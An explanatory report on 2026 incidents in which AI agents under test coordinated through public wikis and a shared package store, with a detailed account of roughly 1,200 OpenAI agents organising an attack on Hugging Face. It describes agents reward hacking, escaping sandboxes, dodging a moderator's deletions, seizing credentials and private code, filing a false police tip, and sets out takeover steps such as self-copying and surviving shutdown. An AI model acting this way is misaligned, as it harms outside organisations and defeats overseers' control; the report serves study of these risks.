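# Whether autonomous AI agents could coordinate across the internet, and what the runaway-agent incidents show

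## The question and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many actions towards a task without a person approving each one. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past the limits the company had set for them and left one another messages in shared file stores and on public websites. In July several hundred of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, another AI developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, then disclosed incidents in their own tests.

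In September, Ortutay (2026) asked in the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, "Could a swarm of AI agents take over the entire internet?" Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just written that such a takeover might be six to 12 months away. Sceptics replied that the summer's "rogue" agents had been working towards goals that people set. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents had done what they were trained to do.

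The sceptics' objection concerns how to describe what agents did over the summer. It could be right without making the forecast wrong, because the forecast concerns what agents could do. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to get a test score does as much damage there as one with plans of its own.

"Take over" is also vague. Ortutay mentions attacks on power grids, water and transport systems and banks, and recalls how one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024. Amodei describes a takeover using a botnet, which in ordinary security usage is a large set of hijacked devices controlled remotely, as the Chinese outlet DoNews explains in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖?* (2026). In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and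 Wi-Fi routers. Criminals therefore already control a small part of the internet in this sense, and the forecast is about AI agents controlling far more of it. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found security experts unsure that agents could do this.

### Agents, instances and sandboxes

The language model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text. A fairly ordinary program around it gives the model its instructions, looks in the model's output for a command (such as a search or some code to run), carries the command out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces an answer or time runs out. The American broadcaster PBS describes an agent as a large language model with access to tools and a set of instructions, and people can build one at home.

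An instance, or run, is one running copy of a model working on one task. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that many computers can load at once. Each instance has its own task and its own record of what it has done, and it has no access to what other instances are doing unless somebody connects them.

Developers start thousands of instances because a model may solve a hard task on one try and fail it on the next. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers went to OpenAI's premises to examine the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning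 and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, across several models. If OpenAI spread them evenly across the tasks, each task had twenty or more runs.

Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* gives a "relatively mundane" explanation for the "swarm". There were many agents because OpenAI had started them, not because one agent had copied itself. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on one unreleased model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1) and Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". This report calls it "the internal research model".

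A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out an agent's actions and limits what those actions can reach. "Isolated" needs some care, because the summer's incidents began from three different arrangements:

- OpenAI had cut its sandboxes off from the internet but let them fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. Many sandboxes used the same store, and the store itself had a connection to the internet. Agents found weaknesses in it and got out that way.
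- Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains.
- AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests, and some agents then used it for things the testers had not sanctioned.

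Only OpenAI's agents broke out of anything to reach the internet. Anthropic's went through an open door, and AISI's had been let through it.

### Scorers, rewards and written reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", arbitrary data that serves as proof of the break-in. Tens of thousands of runs are too many to mark by hand, so a program called a scorer marks them. A scorer checks only what its designers thought to include, so an agent that gets the right flag some other way may pass without showing the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

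Reinforcement learning, a method of training, uses the same kind of scoring. The model attempts a task many times, the scorer gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. An evaluation uses the score only to measure the model, without changing its weights. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another in May, during training. They attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Habits from training can still carry over to an evaluation, and OpenAI thinks this may have happened. Complicated cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal research model, and the training had reinforced it.

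That cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an AI player learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Most cases are about as simple, such as an agent finding the answers on a public website or in the saved history of the code it is supposed to repair. In one of the more elaborate cases, an agent asked to recreate a software package obtained the original and submitted that. Reward hacking does not have to involve computer hacking, but in the July case it happened to, because the agents broke into a real company's servers to cheat on a test about breaking into software.

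Much of what investigators know about the agents' reasons comes from the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. On 12 May, an agent in training that was missing a file wrote, "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." It then left the note anyway. The chain of thought shows that the agent meant the note for other agents and doubted that any would answer, whereas a log of its actions would have shown little more than an oddly named upload. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 such transcripts, all extremely long, and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

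### Three claims that news reports run together

"Rogue" has become the usual word for all this, and it covers too much. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions did not explicitly include. By that standard an AI assistant that booked its owner a gym class in August, and pushed another customer off the waiting list to do it, went rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Whatever one calls the agents, headlines about them tend to mix three claims:

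- *Unsanctioned communication*: agents exchanged messages that their developer had not permitted.
- *Joint action*: agents acted together on the strength of those messages.
- *Escape from control*: people could no longer direct or stop the agents.

An invented case shows how much these differ. A company gives a twenty-question quiz to two instances of the same model, A and B. The company wants them to work alone, and each has time for about ten questions. Both can save files to a shared folder. A saves a file whose name contains its answer to question 3 and a request for the answer to question 8. B lists the folder's contents and sees the name.

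That is unsanctioned communication, and it would end there if B ignored it. But B posts an answer to question 8, and the two agree that A will do the odd-numbered questions and B the even ones. They are now also acting jointly, and each hands in twenty answers instead of the ten it could have managed alone.

Neither instance has escaped. Both run on the company's computers, where an employee can stop the quiz by ending the two processes, and the file left in the folder cannot restart them. An escape would require a different kind of act, such as A getting a copy of the model running on a machine the company cannot reach, or disabling the command that would stop it. Sharing more or better answers would not accomplish this, and one agent could in principle escape without another agent's help.

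The case is harder if nobody at the company looks in the folder for a week. The staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but they did not know there was anything to stop. OpenAI was in roughly this position in July, when its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days before an alert led the company to begin shutting down the test. Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether such a case counts.

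The quiz is close to what happened. In the spring, agents used a German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, as Axios recounts in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story by Seetharaman and Satter that first made the episode public, refers to "a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents" in its first sentence. The story gives strong evidence that the agents communicated and good evidence that they acted jointly. It also describes messages about keeping their notes available after a shutdown, which is a much smaller thing than an agent surviving an attempt to stop it.

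"Escape" can mean two things. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warns that agents may "swarm and escape their testing environments". An agent that gets out of a sandbox can reach things it should not, but its model still runs on the developer's machines, where staff can stop it. In a full escape, the AI system would run on computers its developer does not control and cannot switch off.

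### The steps the feared scenario needs

For a swarm to take over a large part of the internet and keep it, agents would have to do roughly the following:

1. reach the internet from wherever their developer runs them;
2. find other agents, or places where other agents have left messages;
3. divide the work, so that the group achieves what a single run could not;
4. have some reason to help one another, although each has its own task;
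5. copy themselves, which means getting working copies of their model running on other machines;
6. survive shutdown, so that enough copies keep going when people try to stop them.

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet, found one another and divided up work, and OpenAI says they had powerful incentives to communicate. The scenario goes beyond those events, which involved two companies, because its agents also copy themselves and survive. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told Ortutay how that could happen. An agent would arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware, and its developer would then have no machine of its own to switch off.

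Completing one of the six steps can make others easier, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make almost any scenario look less likely than it is. For example, agents that had found a way onto the internet posted the method on their message board, and more agents got out as a result. People can also supply a missing step. Aguirre thinks it is easy to imagine an adversary using such systems against critical infrastructure, in which case the agents would need no motive of their own. Serious harm also doesn't require all six steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to copy themselves to do it.

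### Timeline, May to October 2026

Dates for events inside OpenAI, and for the attack itself, come from OpenAI's own account.

- 11 May: agents first try to edit a group of German-language wikis, according to the researchers' report as summarised by tbreak.
- 12 May: an agent in training at OpenAI leaves a note in the package store, asking other agents for a missing file.
- 24 May: an agent makes the first successful edit to the wikis.
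- 26 May: an agent in training reaches the internet through the package store.
- May: attackers hit the software package site RubyGems; a September investigation blames OpenAI agents, which the site had not confirmed when DoNews reported it.
- 2 June: the German wiki's moderator notices spam posts, according to Business Today (2026).
- 19 June: agents on the wiki create backup pages to get around the moderator's deletions.
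- 26 June: agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's package store.
- 4 July: heavy agent activity brings the store down; OpenAI later rebuilds it, which wipes the messages.
- 8 July: agents taking ExploitGym set up a new message board in the rebuilt store.
- 11 July: agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 19 July: a security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
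- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.
- 25 to 28 July: agents in AISI's tests take unsanctioned action on the live internet, 19 instances in 122 attempts, in figures that Willison (2026) quotes from the institute's paper.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April.
- 4 August: AISI discloses its incident, as described in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).
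- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues publish their investigation.
- 4 September: Seetharaman and Satter reveal the wiki episode.
- 5 September: OpenAI acknowledges it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).
- 9 September: researchers say the agents reached at least 12 more websites, reports Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.
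- 12 September: Amodei publishes his forecast and calls for a slowdown, as covered by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*.
- 9 October: Anthropic discloses that its agents sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip and submitted a federal form against instructions, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*.

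## How separate agents found one another online

To share anything, separate runs of a model have to end up reading and writing in the same place without being told where.

OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file on an outside system, usually as a form of memory. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so it makes sense for an agent to save links and half-finished results somewhere. Another agent using the same system for its own task would find the file, which showed that it could write there too. After the second agent replied, a third would find a conversation rather than a stray file, and would have more reason to join in. The example OpenAI gives as typical resembles the invented quiz, but the agent puts its answer and its request in a web address instead of a file name. The address appears on an index page that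 other agents can open.

Some notes were written to others from the start, not kept as memory, such as the 12 May request for a missing file, although the agent that wrote it expected no reply. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, found other notes when it searched its sites for OpenAI's agents, and it published the results in October. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that agents that were probably OpenAI's had kept these notes about their tasks in a note-taking tool the foundation hosts, but that this "did not appear to turn into coordination".

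Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared environment "stigmergy". The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a plan or a leader. When a termite drops a pellet of mud, other termites become more likely to drop theirs nearby, and the pellets build up into a pillar. The termites don't have to meet or even be there on the same day. Agents' notes work in the same way but can carry far more information, including answers, questions and directions to other notes.

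### Choosing the same place without talking

Unlike termites, which share one nest, agents on the open web have millions of sites to choose from. A note helps other agents only if they are likely to look where it was left.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the human version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York City they would go to meet someone if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an answer that stands out so that each person expects the other to expect it. He also asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their answer matched a partner's. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. Two people drawn at random from a population that split this way would match about 75% of the time ((36/42)² + (6/42)² ≈ 0.755), compared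 with 50% if they tossed coins to decide.

The same sum works for websites. Suppose that two agents each choose one site, independently, and that each has probability pᵢ of choosing site i. Both choose site i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. They could meet at any of the n sites, so the chance that they choose the same one is

P = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

P depends heavily on how evenly choices are spread across sites. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 sites. If all are equally likely, P is 1,000 × (1/1,000)², or 0.001. If instead a quarter of all choices fall on one site and the rest spread evenly over the other 999, the favourite site contributes 0.25² = 0.0625 and the others together add less than 0.001, so P is about 0.063. The two agents are then about 63 times as likely to meet, the same chance they would have with about 16 equally likely sites.

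The difference matters more with many agents. If 200 agents each pick one site, the even spread produces about 20 matching pairs, most of them at different sites, and each pair can swap a couple of answers. In the bunched case, about 50 of the 200 pick the same site, which is enough agents to keep a message board going.

Real agents also have some advantages that the formula leaves out. Schelling's respondents had to settle on a time as well as a place, but an agent can leave a note that another agent reads days later, as long as nobody has deleted it. Agents can also try more than one site. If two agents each try 20 of the 1,000 sites at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that they try at least one site in common. The second agent still has to open the right page on that site and recognise the note as a message.

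Copies of one model have the same weights, so with similar instructions they choose from the same distribution. This helps them meet because a model tends to favour some answers over others, and its copies favour the same ones. If two copies chose evenly among 1,000 sites, they would meet only once in 1,000 tries. Two different models may favour different sites. If each sends a quarter of its choices to a different favourite and spreads the rest evenly, their chance of meeting is about 0.0009, slightly lower than if neither had a favourite. Agents from several companies would therefore find it harder to assemble into a swarm, unless their models happen to favour the same sites.

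### Six weeks on a German wiki

The best-documented meeting place on the public web is DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (2026) describes it as 25 years old and largely inactive. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective, a research group, wrote about the wiki on 4 September 2026 in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

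After the attack on Hugging Face, they looked for traces of AI agents elsewhere online, using an AI model to help them think of places to search. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a dated summary of what they found.

The agents' task was to look up answers on the web within a time limit. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* (2026) notes that the task contained no instruction to collaborate. According to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (2026), the researchers think that OpenAI let the agents read websites but not post to them. But some older wikis have quirks that let visitors edit in non-standard ways, and the agents exploited them.

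According to Willison's timeline, agents made "test link" edits on 11 May on a practice page for UseModWiki, an old wiki program. DseWiki appears to run on that program or a variant of it. From 24 May, agents were leaving collections of links on DseWiki. tbreak reports that they began to address one another and pool their answers only in June. OpenAI describes the same order, with notes first and conversation later.

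A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began removing them. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week, most of what they ever wrote there.

The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. By 19 June the agents had worked this out, and they began saving copies under names that started with "ZZZ" so that the copies would be deleted last. One agent posted a notice that a deletion sweep appeared to be under way, adding "If this page vanishes, try" and the name of a backup page about construction wages. The notice told agents where to go if they lost their usual page, so that they would not have to find one another all over again.

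Edits fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the runs. A last burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

Most of this is fairly mundane cheating, but the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents shared test answers along with ways around their restrictions, possible ways of attacking the wiki, and ideas for impersonating its moderators. Some also built tools to measure when their runs were being cut off, according to noze. The word "swarm", which has since become the usual name for these agents, appears in three of their posts.

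Three posts is very few compared with the roughly 18,000 the researchers found. Fortune (2026), drawing on the researchers' report, and tbreak, drawing on Reuters, both give a smaller number, "more than 15,000" edits. The numbers most likely differ because one is a count of messages and the other of edits, and a single edit to a wiki page can add several messages or none. The scope may also differ, because noze describes the 18,000 as messages on "public wikis", although ICTbusiness puts them all on DseWiki. "More than 15,000" is also only a minimum, so the true number of edits could be much higher.

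The number of agents is harder to determine. They signed their posts with about 3,700 different names, an average of about five posts per name, but they made the names up, so one agent could have used several names and two agents could have chosen the same one. Redwood Research could put the number of agents on the message board inside OpenAI's package store at roughly 1,200 because its investigators had access to OpenAI's records, but outsiders have only the posts to go on for the wiki.

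The agents on the wiki were also probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan reports that researchers believe the two groups were separate because OpenAI had authorised the wiki agents to use the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had to break out to reach it.

### Why they met there

noze writes that the agents "elected" their meeting point, which makes it sound as if they held a vote. They can't have done so before they had somewhere to hold it. noze's own explanation, in a part headed "A focal point, not a consciousness", needs no election: each agent could have arrived at the wiki by itself, for the same reasons as the others.

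How the researchers found the site is some evidence for this. They asked Kimi K3, a model that OpenAI did not make, what kinds of software a visitor restricted to reading might still be able to write to. Its list included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis". They then asked for the best-known examples, and UseModWiki came second under wikis. The first question was roughly the one OpenAI's agents faced, and it took only one more to lead people to the same software. Presumably both models had learned this from similar text, much of which is public.

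The ban on posting probably made it easier for the agents to meet. It ruled out nearly all the popular places to leave a message, leaving a small set of old sites where a quirk still let them leave one. By the formula, cutting 1,000 equally likely sites to 50 raises the chance of a match from 0.001 to 0.02, even before any site became a favourite.

But Kimi K3 named a program that many wikis run on, so something else must have made DseWiki the busiest of them, possibly chance alone. On 11 May the agents tried a group of German-language wikis, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that he provides space and software for six of the affected sites. An agent that found one of these wikis could easily have reached the others. If posts accumulated on DseWiki first, later agents that checked several wikis would have found the most to read there and added to it.

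Willison suggests another explanation, that reinforcement learning built knowledge of the wiki into the model. If some runs found answers on DseWiki and scored higher as a result, training would have reinforced going there. After enough updates, new agents would look there by habit, without having read any instruction to do so. If so, deleting the posts would not have removed the habit, and agents could have met at the same address again.

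Training can't explain the first arrivals, because it reinforces what earlier runs did, and according to the researchers' dates no agent had managed to write to DseWiki before 24 May. The agents also seem to have been searching in May rather than heading for a known address. Slade Byrd told Nolan that they "tried a variety of venues". Training could well explain why so many came in June, but so could the growing number of useful posts, or OpenAI having started more runs that week.

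OpenAI has not confirmed any of these explanations. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026) reprints a statement in which the company acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". Satter and Seetharaman report that by 9 September it had not publicly explained how or why the agents used those sites as message boards. Shared knowledge of old wiki software is the best-supported account of how the first agents got there. The training hypothesis is plausible, and OpenAI could test it by giving saved versions of the model from before and after the surge the same task, without a live connection, and recording which sites each one tries first. If only the later version requests DseWiki by name, its knowledge of the site came from training.

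### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was sharing sites the report had not mentioned. He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. "This could be like one island," he told Axios. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September.

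Other searchers counted different numbers of sites. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found messages on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new ones, and Von Arx's group had 23. Reuters could not verify each claim. But all the investigators its reporters spoke to agreed that the number was above ten, and most named the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners (services that turn a long web address into a short one) run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

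Most of the finds are small, often a handful of posts, and many of the sites are obscure. The obscure ones include a hobbyist site about text-editing software, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. Nolan reports that agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. On some text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a single task on Iowa cancer statistics.

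*URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* (Zenity Labs, 2026) reports about 1,000 messages spread over four web services. Most contain links and data and aren't addressed to anyone in particular, so Zenity Labs thinks the agents were using them as a common store of results. It also suspects that there are more message boards to find, because some other page must have linked to the messages for them to appear in indexes of links between web pages.

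The agents' posts were therefore heavily concentrated, with more than 15,000 edits on one wiki and far fewer on any other site that searchers have checked. It would be a mistake to put these figures into the formula for P, because the formula assumes that agents choose independently, and an agent that follows a link to a busy site does not. Where the agents posted is a poor guide to where each would have gone alone.

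The evidence that OpenAI's agents wrote the posts is strong for DseWiki, because OpenAI has acknowledged the episode. On other sites, investigators have mostly looked for text identical to that on DseWiki, similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions at around the same time. They traced some posts to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but Azure has many other customers, so an Azure address is weak evidence unless the content also matches. Axios reports that volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company.

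Searching by resemblance will also turn up more agents like those on DseWiki and miss agents that worked on other tasks or wrote differently. Zenity Labs found some borderline cases. About a third of the messages it found use the same technique as the rest but concern subjects absent from the original report, such as the history of a private school in Srinagar and the result of a South African cycle race. Zenity Labs suggests that these belong to other rounds of a similar task, but says this is unconfirmed. A few dozen more are bare tests with nothing to show where they came from.

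Some messages could be fake. Anyone can edit an open wiki, and since 4 September anyone has been able to download the researchers' data and copy the agents' names and style. Messages that first appeared after that date are therefore weak evidence. Earlier messages are stronger evidence, particularly if a third party recorded when they appeared, as the indexes did for Zenity Labs' messages between 10 May and 20 July.

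Even a genuine trace of agent activity may not be a message to other agents. DeGraff linked some of the activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt, where agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times and, in the process, written their queries for FBI crime data into a public log. Other agents could have read the log, but that doesn't show that it was meant for them or that any of them read it. Counts of "sites the agents used to communicate" may include a few sites like this one.

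The Wikimedia Foundation's findings are a useful check because they come from a site owner rather than from people looking for a swarm. The foundation found edits to its wikis, failed attempts to exploit its note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all the edits were tests on pages that general readers would not see. The foundation says only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents. The agents did not gather on Wikipedia, the most famous wiki in the world, so fame cannot be all that makes a site a focal point. A forgotten wiki suited them better because it accepted their edits and the one moderator who noticed could not keep up.

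### Test runs that met on GitHub

All the cases so far concern agents known or thought to be OpenAI's, so the behaviour could come from how that company trains its models. The *Incident Report* (2026) by AISI, the British government's testers, makes this less likely. It covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The runs were separate from one another, and the 19 unsanctioned actions came from ten of them, with 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

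One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these.

This resembles the German wiki case on a smaller scale, but the agents could find one another more easily. AISI had given them internet access, so they did not have to search for a site with the right quirk. GitHub is about the most obvious place for a model to look for anything to do with code, and the runs used only two ranges, so many agents would have been searching for the same terms. There may also have been many repositories to find. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report, says that Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories (project folders) in a single run.

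AISI observed a small number of events under unusual conditions, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off, and cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world and not a fictional part of the test. That uncertainty matters much more for judging what the agents intended than for judging whether they could find one another, because the later agents picked up the accounts and instructions either way.

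These incidents are weaker evidence that agents from different companies could cooperate. Nearly all the unsanctioned actions AISI reported came from copies of one model, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face, and copies of one model should find it easiest to choose the same place. Kimi K3's answers suggest that models from different developers might sometimes choose the same place too. A better test would be to give agents from two developers the same task, with no shared channel, and measure how often one finds the other's notes.

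## How 1,200 agents organised themselves on a message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another more easily than those on the German wiki. OpenAI had given their sandboxes a shared package store, so an agent that searched the store for something useful was already where the others met. About 1,200 agents met there and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of them used the board.

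Two long accounts cover those days. OpenAI's technical report lists which systems the agents got into and when. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned. Both give times in UTC.

### A request for help

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Each agent had a budget that limited how much reasoning it could do before its run ended, and some budgets allowed several days' work.

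One agent's task was to break into a program through a specific bug. On the afternoon of 8 July it found that it could create folders in the package store, and it spent about seven hours looking for a way to use this. By then it had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded everything the bug produced, and it had noticed other agents using the store. At about 23:00 it created a folder named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA".

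PHASEONE is short for the program's name, the number identifies the bug, and "no consumer" means that no other part of the program uses the bug's output. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841. The "zz" put these names first, because the standard tool for reading the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order. The "ZZZ" names on the German wiki had served a different purpose.

A human reader could understand little of such a message, but the agents often seemed to follow one another immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they shared the missing context because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board had already been running elsewhere in the store for about five hours, but the new one soon became much busier.

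Within an hour of the first message, an agent called c03220 suggested that agents could calculate their flags from public information without breaking into anything. Another agent later obtained its real flag and confirmed that the calculated one matched. Any agent could then have handed in its calculated flag and received full marks.

But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also read a record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended bug. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in the record. Most of the agents' large projects over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, came out of their efforts to get past the check they expected.

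### From leaked tokens to private source code

On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It held records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had a login.

An agent called 38148c took up the request the next day and found Hugging Face users' publicly visible access tokens, which work like passwords. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. For the rest of that day, agents tried ordinary methods, such as asking for access to private datasets, mostly without success.

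Early on 11 July, 38148c found a flaw that made one of Hugging Face's servers return internal files. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. Over the next few hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran commands on a production server, which runs the company's live service. The table follows OpenAI's list of events.

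| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | Control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Leaked access tokens of Hugging Face users |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Internal files from a Hugging Face production server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a production server |
| 11–12 July, around midnight | Administrator-level read access to a cluster (a group of servers that work as one system) |
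| 12 July, 16:18 | Credentials for databases, the company's messaging platform and dozens of outside services |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code |

In all, agents ran commands on 41 production servers and gained complete control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 attackers by having an AI model search the records for agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly aided the attack, for example by looking for leaked credentials. Some of these agents took part only briefly, and far fewer than 700 broke into anything themselves. About 95% of the 700 ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

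At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think some outside process killed the runs. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, then turned back to OpenAI's own package store.

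According to OpenAI's dates, the agents got the source code and many of the credentials after those eleven coordinators had gone. Stopping the coordinators therefore did not end the attack, although it became much smaller. The tokens, tools and instructions were still on the board, where any agent could pick them up.

### Who gave out the work

PHASEONE-big did the most to organise the board before the attack. It arrived on the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. OpenAI has redacted part of its name, and the "big" is what Wijk and colleagues put in the gap.

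PHASEONE-big introduced itself and asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. The older agent reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a compressed file of findings. PHASEONE-big learned from the file that someone had already examined one piece of code, so it didn't need to. It also learned that the agents on the board could calculate flags but thought the scorer was too strict to accept them.

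PHASEONE-big was itself poisoned, so it wanted ways to make a flag look honestly won and to remove the evidence that it had seen one. It decided to delegate, and it wanted agents to stop repeating one another's work, reasoning, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." By about 13:00 it had handed out 31 assignments. In one early message, it told another agent which parts of a system to examine and which parts it would take itself, and asked that agent to avoid duplication.

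PHASEONE-big went on to send hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were running the attack. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE-big. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 15% to 50%.

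PHASEONE-big sent a number of assignments once the attack on Hugging Face had begun, though it was not one of the main coordinators. Like other agents, it wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It also hoped, as some others did, that Hugging Face's computers supplied the programs that ExploitGym agents had to break into, because agents could then swap in easier ones. It sent agents to look for a connection, though it told them the two systems were probably separate, and they found none. PHASEONE-big then seems to have lost interest, and its record ends shortly afterwards.

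Agents often joined projects with little deliberation, and those that found the board during the attack usually took part soon after arriving. Agents called a line of work a "lane", and one newcomer reasoned, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane." During the attack, JAN183411 and an agent called LILY assigned others to lanes. According to OpenAI, some agents looked for weaknesses, some searched for credentials, and others focused on communication. Agents with identical tasks also formed small teams.

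Even so, giving orders was a small part of what happened on the board. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages of 7 to 13 July by their opening words:

- about 37,400 shared information or ideas;
- about 19,300 asked a question or made a request;
- about 6,700 reported or offered results;
- about 3,800 coordinated work, for example by claiming a job or telling others to wait.

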